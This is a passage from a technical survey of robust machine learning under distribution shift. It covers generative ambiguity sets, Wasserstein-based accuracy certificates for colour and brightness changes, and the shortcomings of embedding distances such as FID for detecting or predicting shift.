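Wen and Yang go further and replace the ball altogether. Their main tool is a diffusion model, a generator that learns to remove noise from data and can then turn pure noise into new examples. Let $P_\psi$ be the distribution that the generator produces with parameters $\psi$, and let $J(\psi)$ be its error in reconstructing the real training data. The robust problem becomes

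$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\psi:\,J(\psi)\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{P_\psi}[\ell(\theta;Z)].$$

The worst case now ranges over generators that still perform well on the real data. Training alternates between two stages. The first adjusts the generator to produce examples that raise the predictor's loss, with a penalty that increases whenever $J$ exceeds $\epsilon$. The second trains the predictor on a dataset drawn from the generator.

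Wen and Yang prove that $\mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P_\psi)$ is at most $J(\psi)$ plus terms that do not depend on $\psi$. With the arguments in this order, the divergence becomes infinite if the generator never produces something that occurs in the real data, but the generator can still produce new things. That solves the problem of support but gives only a weak assurance of realism. A generator that produced real data 90% of the time and nonsense the other 10% would have a divergence of only $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.1. This divergence is the Burg entropy, whose balls have this weakness in general. The limit on $J$ may be stricter than the theorem shows, but any realism in the new examples depends mostly on how well the generator extrapolates.

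The results are still good. Wen and Yang trained models to forecast carbon emissions from electricity, using Californian data from 2023 and 2024, and tested them on 14 datasets from other years and from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. The table gives the mean squared error.

| Method | Average error | Worst dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |
| Wasserstein ball | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
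| Kullback-Leibler ball | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Ordinary training plus diffusion-generated data | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| Kullback-Leibler ball, worst case from a generator | 0.0259 | 0.0820 |
| Wasserstein ball in a generator's internal space | 0.0230 | 0.0681 |
| Generative ambiguity set | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |

Training with the generative set cut the average error by 63.7% compared with ordinary training, while training with the Wasserstein ball cut it by 24.0%. Some of the generative set's gain probably comes from the generated data, since adding such data to ordinary training was enough to beat the Wasserstein ball. The comparison also used a different Wasserstein algorithm from that of Sinha and colleagues. Forecasting emissions does not test whether a set excludes changes of meaning, whereas a task with images of 1s and 7s would.

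These experiments also show that a larger Wasserstein distance from the training data doesn't always mean a larger error. With ordinary training, the error was 0.0946 on Queensland's 2023 data, at a distance of 0.20, but 0.0696 on its 2021 data, at a distance of 0.31. The full results contradict Wen and Yang's 2025 statement that all the methods did better on datasets at a smaller distance.

The same group has applied the idea to decisions as well as forecasts. *3D-Learning* (Wen, Fan and Yang, 2026) uses a diffusion-based set to decide how much computing capacity to reserve for a language model when demand may shift, and reports better average and worst-case results than other robust methods.

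### Wasserstein distance in the new methods

Much of the recent work combines generative models with Wasserstein distances. *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, a tutorial by Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026), treats a generator as a transport map that carries the historical distribution to a harsher but still plausible one. A Wasserstein distance measures how far the map moves the distribution, and the generator can draw examples from the result. Wen and Yang use Wasserstein distance to describe the main weakness of their method. If the nearest distribution that the generator can produce is a distance $\Gamma$ from the true worst case, their bound on the error in finding the worst case grows by $\Gamma$ times the Lipschitz constant of the loss.

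In *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift*, Luo, Chada and colleagues (2026) use Wasserstein balls to analyse how distribution shift affects diffusion models. A diffusion model estimates the *score*, the gradient of the log density of the data after noise is added. Luo and colleagues ask how wrong a score learned from one distribution can be on another within $W_2$ distance $\varepsilon$. Two distributions this close can still have very different scores, because the score depends on fine local detail. Noise smooths out that detail, so the scores can differ most when there is little noise.

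For $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions, with noise levels running from time $t_0$ to time $T$, they construct an estimator whose worst-case error is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{T-t_0}\left(\frac{1}{n\,t_0^{d/2}}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{t_0}\right).$$

Inside the brackets, the first term comes from having a finite sample and shrinks as $n$ grows. The second comes from the shift and quadruples when the radius doubles. It does not depend on $n$, so more data from the original distribution does not reduce it. They also prove that, when the radius and $t_0$ are small, no estimator can improve on the second term by more than a constant factor.

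## Certifying accuracy under changes of colour, hue and brightness

A change of lighting alters every pixel in a photograph, so the Euclidean distance between the original and the altered image is large. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) keeps the Wasserstein distance but uses the size of the colour, hue or brightness change that turns one image into the other as the ground cost. This makes it possible to guarantee a classifier's accuracy under clearly visible shifts. The guarantee covers accuracy itself and holds for any network, whereas the pixel-space method of Sinha and colleagues bounds only the average loss and needs a smooth network.

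### Measuring the transformation instead of the pixels

A *parameterized transformation* $T(x,\theta)$ takes an image $x$ and a list of numbers $\theta$ and returns a changed image. For colour shifts, $\theta=(\theta_R,\theta_G,\theta_B)$ has one number per colour channel. The transformation multiplies the red values by $2^{\theta_R}$, the green by $2^{\theta_G}$ and the blue by $2^{\theta_B}$, then rescales the image so that its largest value is 1. For example, $\theta=(1,-1,0)$ doubles red, halves green and leaves blue unchanged before the rescaling.

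Kumar and colleagues require that $T(x,0)=x$ and that two transformations in a row amount to one whose parameters are the sum:

$$T(T(x,\theta_1),\theta_2)=T(x,\theta_1+\theta_2).$$

They call the second condition additive composability. Doubling the red twice, for instance, is the same as applying $\theta_R=2$ once. The ground cost is then the size of the smallest transformation that does the job:

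$$d_T(x_1,x_2)=\min\{\|\theta\| : T(x_1,\theta)=x_2\},$$

or infinity if no $\theta$ turns $x_1$ into $x_2$. As in the pixel-space method, changing the label also costs infinity.

The colour shift $(1,-1,0)$ turns a plain white image of 32 by 32 pixels pink, with channel values of 1, 0.25 and 0.5. The transformation has a cost of $\sqrt2$, about 1.4, while the Euclidean distance between the two images is about 29. Doubling the image's width and height would double the Euclidean distance but leave the cost unchanged.

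### How random noise produces a guarantee

Accuracy has no finite Lipschitz constant, so Kumar and colleagues add noise by applying the transformation to each input with random parameters $\delta$ before the network makes a prediction. Let $\bar h(x,y)$ be the probability that the network then predicts $y$. This probability changes gradually as $x$ changes, even if the network's own predictions change abruptly.

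How gradually depends on the noise. Let $\psi$ be an increasing, concave function such that the total variation between $\delta$ and $\theta+\delta$ is at most $\psi(\|\theta\|)$. The theorem is that whenever $W_1(P,Q)\le\varepsilon$ under the cost $d_T$,

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_P[\bar h]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\bar h]\bigr|\le\psi(\varepsilon).$$

The proof begins with an image $x_1$ and its transformed version $x_2=T(x_1,\theta)$. The noisy version of $x_1$ is $T(x_1,\delta)$, and by additive composability the noisy version of $x_2$ is $T(x_1,\theta+\delta)$. These are the same function applied to $\delta$ and to $\theta+\delta$, and applying the same function to two random quantities cannot increase the total variation between them. The total variation between the noisy images is therefore at most $\psi(\|\theta\|)$. Total variation bounds the difference in the probability of any event, so the probability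 that the network outputs $y$ differs between the two noisy images by at most $\psi(\|\theta\|)$.

Now take a coupling $\gamma$ of $P$ and $Q$ with average cost at most $\varepsilon$. Since the average is finite, paired images have the same label with probability 1. Averaging over the pairs gives

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_P[\bar h]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\bar h]\bigr|\le\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\psi(d_T)]\le\psi(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[d_T])\le\psi(\varepsilon),$$

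where the second inequality is Jensen's inequality for concave functions.

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, $\psi(\varepsilon)=\mathrm{erf}\bigl(\varepsilon/(2\sqrt2\,\sigma)\bigr)$, where erf is the error function from statistics. The table shows the resulting guarantees for a model that is 90% accurate on noisy source images.

| Shift $\varepsilon$ | Largest possible loss, $\psi(\varepsilon)$ | Guaranteed accuracy |
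|---|---|---|
| $\sigma/4$ | 10 points | 80% |
| $\sigma/2$ | 20 points | 70% |
| $\sigma$ | 38 points | 52% |
| $2\sigma$ | 68 points | 22% |

For small shifts, doubling the noise halves the possible loss. But more noise makes the images harder to classify, which lowers the 90% from which the loss is subtracted.

To compute the certificate, Kumar and colleagues measured accuracy on 100,000 noisy samples, took a lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence, and subtracted $\psi(\varepsilon)$. This took only about 25 seconds per model. *Provable Robustness Against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023), the version published a year later, points out that the method never requires computing a Wasserstein distance. The user does have to choose which $\varepsilon$ to plan for.

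### Results on small photographs

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The simplest result is for hue, which is an angle on the colour wheel. If the noise rotates the hue by a random angle from the full circle, an image and a hue-shifted copy of it have exactly the same distribution of noisy versions. Then $\psi=0$, and Kumar and colleagues certified an accuracy of 87.9% for hue shifts of any size. For colour shifts, they kept one randomly chosen colour channel and blanked the other two, which gave a certified accuracy of 87.1% for shifts of any size.

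Both guarantees are constant because the noise destroys the information that the shift would have changed. This reduces accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10, where colour rarely decides the class. But a classifier that has to tell ripe tomatoes from green ones would do little better than guess if the images' hues were randomised, so its guarantee of about 50% would be useless even though it held for every hue shift.

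With Gaussian colour noise, the certified accuracy declines as $\varepsilon$ grows. In one comparison $\sigma$ was 10, which typically amplifies one channel about a hundred times more than the next, so the network again receives little more than a single channel. For brightness and saturation, the noise was uniform between 0 and $a$ in each parameter, and $\psi(\varepsilon)=\min(\varepsilon/a,1)$. At $a=12$, the certified accuracy falls by at most 8.3 percentage points per unit of $\varepsilon$, and one unit is enough to double an image's average brightness before rescaling.

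Kumar and colleagues compared these certificates with the measured accuracy of two networks that had no noise added at prediction time. The certified accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of an ordinary network under shifts of the same size. For small shifts, the certified accuracy was also close to the measured accuracy of a network trained on randomly transformed images. Training with noise therefore probably accounts for much of the practical benefit, while noise at prediction time makes the proof possible. The shifts in this comparison were random, and a worst-case shift could have lowered the accuracy of both networks further. In the 2023 version, Kumar and colleagues repeated the colour and brightness experiments on photographs of house numbers and found similar trends.

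### Adversarial changes and "unlearnable" data

Adding a number to each pixel, $T(x,\theta)=x+\theta$, is also a parameterized transformation. Its cost is the Euclidean distance, so the theorem covers pixel space too. There it guarantees accuracy against an attacker who can choose how much to change each image, as long as the average change is at most $\varepsilon$. Such an attacker can leave alone the images that are hard to attack and concentrate on the vulnerable ones. Kumar and colleagues ran such an attack on an undefended network, and the network's accuracy fell far below the certified accuracy of their noisy networks.

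The theorem also limits how well "unlearnable" datasets can work. These contain small perturbations that make a network trained on them perform well on other perturbed images but badly on clean ones. People could use them to stop others from training on their photographs. If each perturbation has a length of at most $\varepsilon$ and noise is added at prediction time, the network's accuracy on clean and perturbed images can differ by at most $\psi(\varepsilon)$, even if it was trained only on perturbed images.

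To apply the theorem, Kumar and colleagues had to weaken the original attack slightly by generating each perturbation independently with a fixed model, whereas the original method optimizes the whole dataset together. In their experiments, the defence brought accuracy on perturbed images close to accuracy on clean images, but reduced both substantially. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2024) offers a guarantee to those who perturb data to protect it. It puts an upper limit on the clean accuracy that a network trained on the protected data can reach, but the limit is not tight and applies only to networks whose weights lie in a particular region.

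In pixel space, though, a small average change can again include changes of meaning. With $\sigma=0.4$, one of the noise levels in these experiments, an average change of 0.4 can lower accuracy by 38 points. The same average change is enough to add a ten-pixel bar, which turns a 1 into a 7, to one image in eight.

### Images that no transformation can reach

The distance between two images is infinite when no colour shift can turn one into the other. This is true of a poodle and a greyhound, of a car seen from the front and the same car seen from behind, and of two copies of one photograph that differ by a single grey level in a single pixel. The distance distinguishes small colour changes from large ones but treats all other changes alike, much as total variation treats every pair of different points alike.

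As a result, a few images can make the distance between datasets infinite. If 1% of the target images show a breed that never occurs in the source, every coupling has to move that 1% at infinite cost, so $W_1$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. The argument in the proof still gives a bound, because accuracy on any image can fall by at most 100 points, so the new breed can lower overall accuracy by at most one percentage point. If the other images have an average colour shift of $\sigma/4$, overall accuracy falls by at most about 11 points.

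That helps when only a few target images are not recoloured source images, but in most real shifts there are more than a few. The distance is finite only if the target consists entirely of recoloured source images, in the same proportions, and images from a second camera with a different lens don't meet this condition.

Adding more transformations would extend the cost to more images, but additive composability limits which transformations can be combined, because it implies that their order makes no difference. Rotating a picture and then sliding it sideways gives a different result from sliding it first, so no single transformation of this kind can include both. Letting every pixel change freely would reach every image, but the distance would then be Euclidean again. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that fixed distances, as opposed to learned ones, may not suit perceptual changes. They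 list weather, facial expressions and user preferences as harder cases for future work.

### Later certificates with richer transformations

Later researchers have certified many more kinds of change, mostly for one image at a time. *GSmooth* (2022) extends noise-based certificates to complicated transformations whose compositions have no simple form. *General Lipschitz* (2023) covers several simple transformations applied together.

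Other methods learn the transformation from data. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020), a generator takes an image and a short code and returns an altered image. Limiting the size of the code limits the change, which can be a corruption or a difference in lighting. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) uses such generators to check whether a classifier gives the right label to every altered version of an image. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) includes fog among its examples and notes that the certified radius depends on both the image and the generator. A radius of 1 may therefore allow a much larger change under one generator than under another.

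Accuracy can now also be certified under changes of viewpoint, which a colour cost cannot cover. *Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from a learned three-dimensional model of a scene. It computes upper and lower bounds on every pixel over a small range of camera angles, then checks whether any image within those bounds could change the classifier's answer. The paper covers a full circle around an object by dividing the circle into 62,832 ranges of about 0.006 degrees each.

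| Object | Ranges with correct answers in sampled images | Ranges certified | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19 hours |
| Car | 96.3% | 76.7% | 15 hours |
| Truck | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16 hours |

These are strong guarantees for a realistic change, but each applies to one object in one scene, and only if the three-dimensional model matches reality.

In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) use text prompts to define changes to an image. A vision-language model represents images and sentences as vectors in the same space and assigns an image to the class whose description is closest. The prompts "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza" define a plane in that space. Yang and colleagues rotate the part of the image's vector that lies in this plane and keep the rest fixed. At angle $\varphi$,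 the difference between the scores of any two classes has the form $A\cos\varphi+B\sin\varphi+C$, so they can solve for the exact angles at which the predicted class changes. The model classified one photograph of gyoza as "gyoza" for 77% of the way to "triangular", and then as "samosa".

The calculation is exact for the vectors, but photographs of increasingly triangular gyoza may not follow the same path. Yang and colleagues measured the share of each kind of path over which the answer stayed the same. For changes of viewpoint, the two shares differed by an average of 8.2 percentage points for cars and 26.8 for aircraft. The test was not fully independent, because they had used the same model to order the real photographs.

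Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, change the content of an image more directly. Their generator has a switch for each of 15 visual attributes of birds, and they certify how many switches can flip without changing the classifier's answer. The certificates hold only for images that the generator can make. A bird with five attributes changed may also belong to a different species, so a classifier that gives the same answer may be wrong. Certificates in pixel space have the same problem, but it becomes more pressing as the transformations come closer to changes of meaning.

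Najafi, Mahdizadeh Sani and Farnia (2025), in *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts*, certify performance across whole distributions. They consider a developer who tests an app on users in Hong Kong and wants to release it in New York. They treat each user's data as a distribution and measure the shift between the two populations with a Wasserstein distance whose ground cost is itself the Wasserstein distance between users' distributions. From the test results they derive limits on the average loss in the new population and on the share of users whose loss exceeds any given level. Najafi and colleagues point out that the developer has to assume a maximum size for the shift, because no certificate for an unseen population is possible without one.

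## Distances computed on a network's learned features

Pixel distance can put a shifted 1 further from the original than a 7, and a colour cost makes photographs of different things infinitely far apart. The most common repair is to run each input through a trained neural network and measure distances between the vectors inside it, called *embeddings*. A network that recognises digits well has to treat 1s in different positions alike, so its embeddings should mostly avoid the first problem. But the ground cost then depends on what the network has learned, and the distance may be meant to predict that same network's failures.

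### Inventing examples from unseen domains

Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, used embeddings to prepare a network for kinds of images that it had never met. Two of them, Namkoong and Duchi, had also worked on the pixel-space method of Sinha and colleagues, and the new method keeps most of its structure. The main change is the ground cost. If $g(x)$ is the output of the network's last hidden layer, the cost of moving one labelled image to another is

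$$c_\theta\bigl((x,y),(x',y')\bigr)=\tfrac12\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2^2+\infty\cdot\mathbf 1\{y\ne y'\}.$$

Volpi and colleagues call the space of these vectors the *semantic space*. They cite earlier work suggesting that distances between a large network's embeddings usually correspond to differences in what the images show. For example, adding colour to a greyscale picture changes nearly every pixel but should barely change the embedding.

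As in pixel space, the method searches around each training example for an image that raises the loss by more than a penalty $\gamma$ times the cost. The procedure is:

1. Train the network normally for a short while (100 steps for digits).
2. Alter the pixels of each training image by gradient ascent (15 steps for digits), to raise the loss without moving the embedding too far.
3. Add the altered images to the training set with their original labels.
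4. Repeat these steps $K$ times, then train on the whole enlarged set.

The cost changes from round to round, because $g$ changes as the network trains.

A short calculation shows where the search goes. The final layer has a weight vector $w_j$ for each class and turns the embedding into class probabilities $p_j$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding is $\sum_j p_jw_j-w_y$, where $y$ is the true label. When $\gamma$ is large, the best move is about $1/\gamma$ times this gradient, and the penalized loss rises by about

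$$\frac{1}{2\gamma}\Bigl\|w_y-\sum_j p_jw_j\Bigr\|_2^2.$$

The search therefore moves the embedding away from the true class and towards other classes that already have high probability. If the network gives an image of an 8 a 40% probability of being a 3, the embedding moves towards the 3s while the label stays 8. Like the pixel-space method, this method assumes that no permitted movement changes the correct label.

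Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested on four other collections. They tried 44 combinations of $\gamma$ and $K$.

| Test set | Ordinary training | $K=4$, $\gamma=1$ | Best of 44 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 28.3% | 33.5% | 34.6% |
| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 54.8% | 58.4% | 60.1% |
| Computer-generated digits | 40.6% | 44.1% | 45.0% |
| Postal digits | 78.9% | 76.8% | 78.8% |

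The method brought modest gains on the three unfamiliar collections but none on postal digits, which look much like MNIST. On computer-generated digits it beat a domain-adaptation algorithm that had access to unlabelled target images, but that algorithm did clearly better on postal digits.

The distance may contribute less than the method's design suggests. With four rounds, accuracy on house numbers stayed between 30.4% and 34.6% as $\gamma$ ranged from $10^{-6}$ to $10^4$. At $\gamma=10^{-6}$ the penalty is probably negligible, leaving little besides the 15-step limit to keep the altered images near the originals, yet accuracy was still 32.8%. Volpi and colleagues did find that the feature distance worked better than the pixel distance when both used $\gamma=10^4$. But the two distances are in different units, so the same $\gamma$ may hold images much closer to their originals with one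 than with the other.

The results on street scenes are stronger. The task was to assign every pixel of a simulated driving image to a class such as road or car. The score was the overlap between the predicted and true regions as a share of their combined area, averaged over classes. When the training images came from a highway, the method improved the score in all 50 combinations of training and test conditions. For example, it raised the score from 10.9 to 22.0 out of 100 when the training images showed the highway at night and the test images showed a city in winter. But when the training images showed the same city in spring, the method lowered the score in nine of ten tests.

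### The Fréchet Inception Distance

The best-known feature distance is the *Fréchet Inception Distance*, or FID, which researchers use to measure how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. Inception-v3, a classifier trained on about a million labelled photographs from ImageNet, converts each image to an embedding of 2,048 numbers. FID is the squared $W_2$ distance between two Gaussian distributions, one fitted to each set of embeddings.

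The Gaussians make the distance easy to compute. Let $P$ and $Q$ have means $\mu_P,\mu_Q$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_P,\Sigma_Q$. For any coupling, the average squared cost is

$$\mathbb{E}\|x-z\|^2=\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_P+\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_Q-2\,\mathrm{tr}\,C,$$

where $C$ is the covariance between $x$ and $z$ under the coupling and the trace, tr, adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Only $C$ depends on the transport plan, so the cheapest plan is the one with the largest $\mathrm{tr}\,C$. In one dimension, the covariance can be at most the product of the standard deviations $s_P$ and $s_Q$, so the cost is at least $(\mu_P-\mu_Q)^2+(s_P-s_Q)^2$. Two Gaussians attain this minimum, because sliding and stretching one bell curve turns it exactly into the other. In many dimensions the same argument gives

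$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\bigl(\Sigma_P+\Sigma_Q-2(\Sigma_P\Sigma_Q)^{1/2}\bigr).$$

The lower bound uses only means and covariances, so it also holds for distributions that aren't Gaussian. Sampling error aside, a large FID therefore guarantees a large $W_2$ distance between the embeddings, but a small FID doesn't rule one out. For example, let $P$ be the standard normal distribution, and let $Q$ put half its probability at $-1$ and half at $1$. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the formula gives zero. The optimal transport plan sends every positive number to 1 and every negative number to $-1$, and the average squared distance moved is $2-2\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.40.

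Chen (2026) proves in *What FID Hides* that for every distribution with a finite, nonzero covariance, there is a different distribution whose FID from it is zero. The proof uses the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, unless the original distribution is already Gaussian, in which case it uses a multidimensional version of the example with $-1$ and $1$.

To illustrate the problem, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, moved four clusters of points in the plane further apart in stages while keeping the overall mean and covariance fixed. The Fréchet distance to the starting distribution stayed at zero, while the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) rose at every stage. Real embeddings are not Gaussian either. Inception-v3 learned to separate 1,000 classes, so its embeddings form clusters, and three standard statistical tests on its embeddings of 30,000 everyday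 photographs strongly rejected the Gaussian assumption.

### Bad images with good scores

Jayasumana and colleagues tested whether this matters for real images by damaging some and recomputing the FID. They used a network that compresses an image into a grid of codes and rebuilds the image from them. Before rebuilding each image, they gave every code a fixed probability of being replaced by a random one. When that probability was 20%, the damage was easy to see, but the FID improved.

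Human raters compared pictures from a full image generator with pictures from a version that had been stopped early to make its output worse. Across 1,633 prompts, they preferred the full generator's picture in 92.5% of cases and the other in 6.9%, but the early-stopped version had the better FID score.

The proposed replacement, CMMD, is MMD with a Gaussian kernel on embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images. Lower is better for both scores in the table.

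| Images | FID | CMMD |
|---|---|---|
| Full generator | 21.40 | 0.721 |
| Generator stopped early | 18.42 | 0.951 |
| Full generator, each code replaced with probability 20% | 18.02 | 1.190 |

CMMD changes both the embedding and the distance, so its success doesn't show which of the two caused FID's errors. KID, an older score that uses MMD on Inception embeddings, also favoured the worse generator, which suggests that the embeddings caused much of the error. This evidence is not conclusive, because KID's kernel compares distributions only through averages of products of up to three coordinates, so KID has a milder form of FID's weakness.

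Chen shows that the formula itself can also fail badly. Starting from random noise, Chen adjusted the pixels of 512 images until the mean and covariance of their Inception embeddings nearly matched those of a set of real photographs. The results still look like noise, yet their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for a fresh set of real photographs. The second figure is this high because 512 images are too few to estimate such a large covariance matrix. KID did not separate the noise from the photographs either.

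This fault remains even with a better embedding. Chen also used DINO, a network trained on images without labels. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, random vectors drawn from a fitted Gaussian scored 33.9, while embeddings of real photographs scored 76.5.

Natural shifts are unlikely to match a mean and covariance this exactly, so Chen's tests of milder changes are more relevant to distribution shift. Chen altered the Inception embeddings of real images in controlled ways and counted how often each measure detected the change, using 200 images per set and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table gives the detection rates on CIFAR-10. MIND is a *sliced* Wasserstein distance, which projects the embeddings onto many lines and averages the one-dimensional distances, without assuming that the embeddings are Gaussian. The classifier test trains a small network to tell the two sets apart.

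| Change | FID | KID | MIND | Classifier | ZID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread reduced by 5% | 8% | 6% | 18% | 3% | 97% |
| Random noise added | 7% | 7% | 5% | 5% | 68% |
| All embeddings moved in one direction | 67% | 97% | 93% | 11% | 91% |
| Two of ten classes removed | 93% | 88% | 83% | 15% | 85% |

The Wasserstein and MMD scores perform similarly here. Both detect movement and missing classes well but do poorly when only the variety of the images changes. The classifier does badly in all these cases, at least with so few training images.

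ZID, Chen's own measure, combines six statistics based on how similar the images within each set are to one another. MMD in effect adds the two sets' internal similarities together, so a rise in one can cancel a fall in the other. ZID also uses the difference between them, which helps it detect when a set has become more uniform. In a separate test, ZID's score tended to rise with severity for all eight kinds of change, while FID tended to fall as the images lost variety, with a rank correlation of $-0.41$.

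### Do feature distances predict accuracy?

Chen's tests measure whether a score detects a change and tracks its severity. People who deploy a model usually care more about whether it will make more mistakes on new data, which often has no labels.

One theoretical reason to expect feature distances to help is that they can bound the rise in average loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the last embedding, $\sum_j p_jw_j-w_y$, has length at most $M$, the largest distance between any two classes' weight vectors. If some transport plan turns the source into the target while every example keeps its label, the average loss can rise by at most $M$ times the average distance the embeddings move. $M$ is easy to compute, unlike the Lipschitz constant of a whole network. But this is only an upper limit on the rise in loss, and unlabelled data are not enough to determine whether such a plan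 exists.

Early results were encouraging. *A Closer Look at Domain Shift for Deep Learning in Histopathology* (2019) introduced a score called *representation shift* for microscope images of tissue. For each of a network's filters (its learned pattern detectors), the score takes the Wasserstein distance between the filter's outputs on the training images and on the new ones, then averages these distances. It is meant as a warning that accuracy may be lower on a new dataset. *WUDA* (2022) adapts the score to labelling every pixel of an image and describes it as highly correlated with accuracy on new data.

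Deng and Zheng, in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020), tried to predict a classifier's accuracy itself. According to *A Framework for Cluster and Classifier Evaluation* (2021), they made many artificial test sets by transforming existing images, then trained a regression model to predict accuracy from statistics of each set's features. Distance from the training set and accuracy had a rank correlation of $-0.9$, so the classifier was almost always less accurate on more distant sets.

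The relationship between distance and accuracy is much weaker outside artificial test sets. *Label-Free Model Evaluation with Semi-Structured Dataset Representations* (2021) described each test set in more detail than a single distance does. Its typical error in estimating accuracy was as low as 1.28 percentage points on artificially corrupted images, but always above 7 points on a collection of real test sets. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021), Guillory and colleagues fitted regressions on artificial shifts and applied them to natural ones, but Fréchet distance, MMD and a classifier-based measure all failed to predict the change in accuracy reliably.

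A distance can track accuracy loss within one family of shifts but fail to do so across families. Suppose a network gives cats the embedding $(-1,0)$ and dogs the embedding $(1,0)$, and predicts "dog" whenever the first coordinate is positive. Adding 5 to the second coordinate of every embedding gives a $W_1$ of 5 and leaves accuracy at 100%. Adding 1.5 to the first coordinate instead gives a $W_1$ of only 1.5, but it moves the cats to $(0.5,0)$, so the network classifies them all as dogs. Among shifts in the same direction, a larger shift usually reduces accuracy more. Artificial test sets made by increasing blur or rotation probably resemble this case, while natural shifts go in many directions.

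Guillory and colleagues got better predictions from the *difference of confidences*, which is how much the network's average confidence in its answers falls between the original data and the new data. If average confidence falls from 92% to 80%, the difference is 12 points. They found that this difference gives a useful estimate of the change in accuracy, and it also needs no labels. In the example, it correctly gives zero for the move of 5, because that move doesn't affect the network's output. But a network can be confidently wrong, and if the right answers change while the images stay the same, neither confidence nor any distance between unlabelled embeddings will change.

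Shift tests also respond weakly to some harmful changes. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) compared MMD with a test that checks one coordinate at a time. When every image had been rotated, moved or zoomed, both tests detected the change from 200 examples. Adversarial changes, which attackers design to cause mistakes, were the hardest to detect. The coordinate test missed them at every sample size, even when they affected every image, and MMD's results fluctuated as the sample grew. Missing classes were also hard to detect. The coordinate test needed 10,000 examples, and MMD detected only the most complete removal.

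### What an embedding leaves out

These failures all occur because a network learns to keep information that helps with its training task and can discard the rest. Two images that differ only in discarded details have the same embedding, so moving one to the other adds nothing to the Wasserstein distance.

Suppose a network learns to detect pneumonia from X-rays, and in the training data all the patients with pneumonia, and none of the healthy ones, came from a hospital that puts a metal marker on its images. The network can classify every training example correctly by detecting the marker, so its embedding may record the marker and nothing about the lungs. Suppose it does, and that at a new hospital the marker appears equally often, but on the X-rays of all the healthy patients and no others. The distribution of embeddings is the same as before, so any Wasserstein distance between the old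 and new distributions is zero, but the network gets every case wrong.

This could be a covariate shift in terms of the full image, since a radiologist who looked at the lungs would give the same answers as before. But it is a concept shift in terms of the embedding, because the same vector should now get a different label. Using a model's own embedding to judge whether the model is safe to use is therefore circular, since the embedding leaves out the information needed to detect the mistake.

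Another network's embedding might include the lungs, but the distance may then respond to things that don't affect the model in use and miss others that do. For example, the standard score for generated video, the Fréchet Video Distance, applies the FID formula to embeddings from a network trained to recognise human actions. Luo, Favero and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond FVD* that these embeddings are insensitive to distortions in time. This may be because a single frame is often enough to tell swimming from archery, so the network could learn its task without recording much about how things move. They replaced the embedding with one from V-JEPA, a network trained to predict missing parts of videos, and the Fréchet distance with MMD. Agreement with human judgements rose by 34% on average.

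In *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) give an especially clear example of a shift that is hard to detect with one description of the images and easy to detect with another. One of their datasets contains real photographs and images that DALL-E generated from the same captions. They first described each image by counting its objects in 1,203 categories. A classifier using these counts ranked a random image from one group above a random image from the other 53% of the time, barely better than chance. They then described each image with ten numbers measuring the amount of coarse and fine detail. A linear classifier using these numbers ranked such pairs correctly 99.6% of the time.

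The texture had changed completely, but the objects had hardly changed. This might be harmless for a model that counts objects. But Zhu and colleagues were studying methods meant to reveal whether a model was trained on a particular image, and the change in texture was enough to invalidate the results. Some methods had seemed to work well but were mostly detecting the difference between the two groups of images. When Zhu and colleagues drew both groups at random from one collection of photographs, no method's ranking was right more than 60% of the time.

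### Several embeddings, broader embeddings and explanations

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to use more than one embedding. Their score, WiRED, takes a sliced Wasserstein distance $\mathrm{SW}$ between the two datasets in each embedding and divides it by the distance between two random parts of the same dataset. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are separate samples from one dataset and $B$ is a sample from the other, the score for embedding $i$ is

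$$\mathrm{WiRED}_i=\frac{\mathrm{SW}_i(A_1,B)}{\mathrm{SW}_i(A_1,A_2)},$$

and the final score is the largest over all the embeddings. A value near 1 means that the datasets differ no more than two samples from the same source. Using an image classifier's features for content and the ten detail numbers for texture, they got 3.00 for the photographs and DALL-E images, and between 0.94 and 1.25 for datasets that should not differ.

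The division also makes distances from different embeddings comparable, since the raw distances have different units. But the maximum only covers kinds of change that at least one embedding records, so somebody still has to think of those changes in advance. The maximum is also high for any large change, harmful or not.

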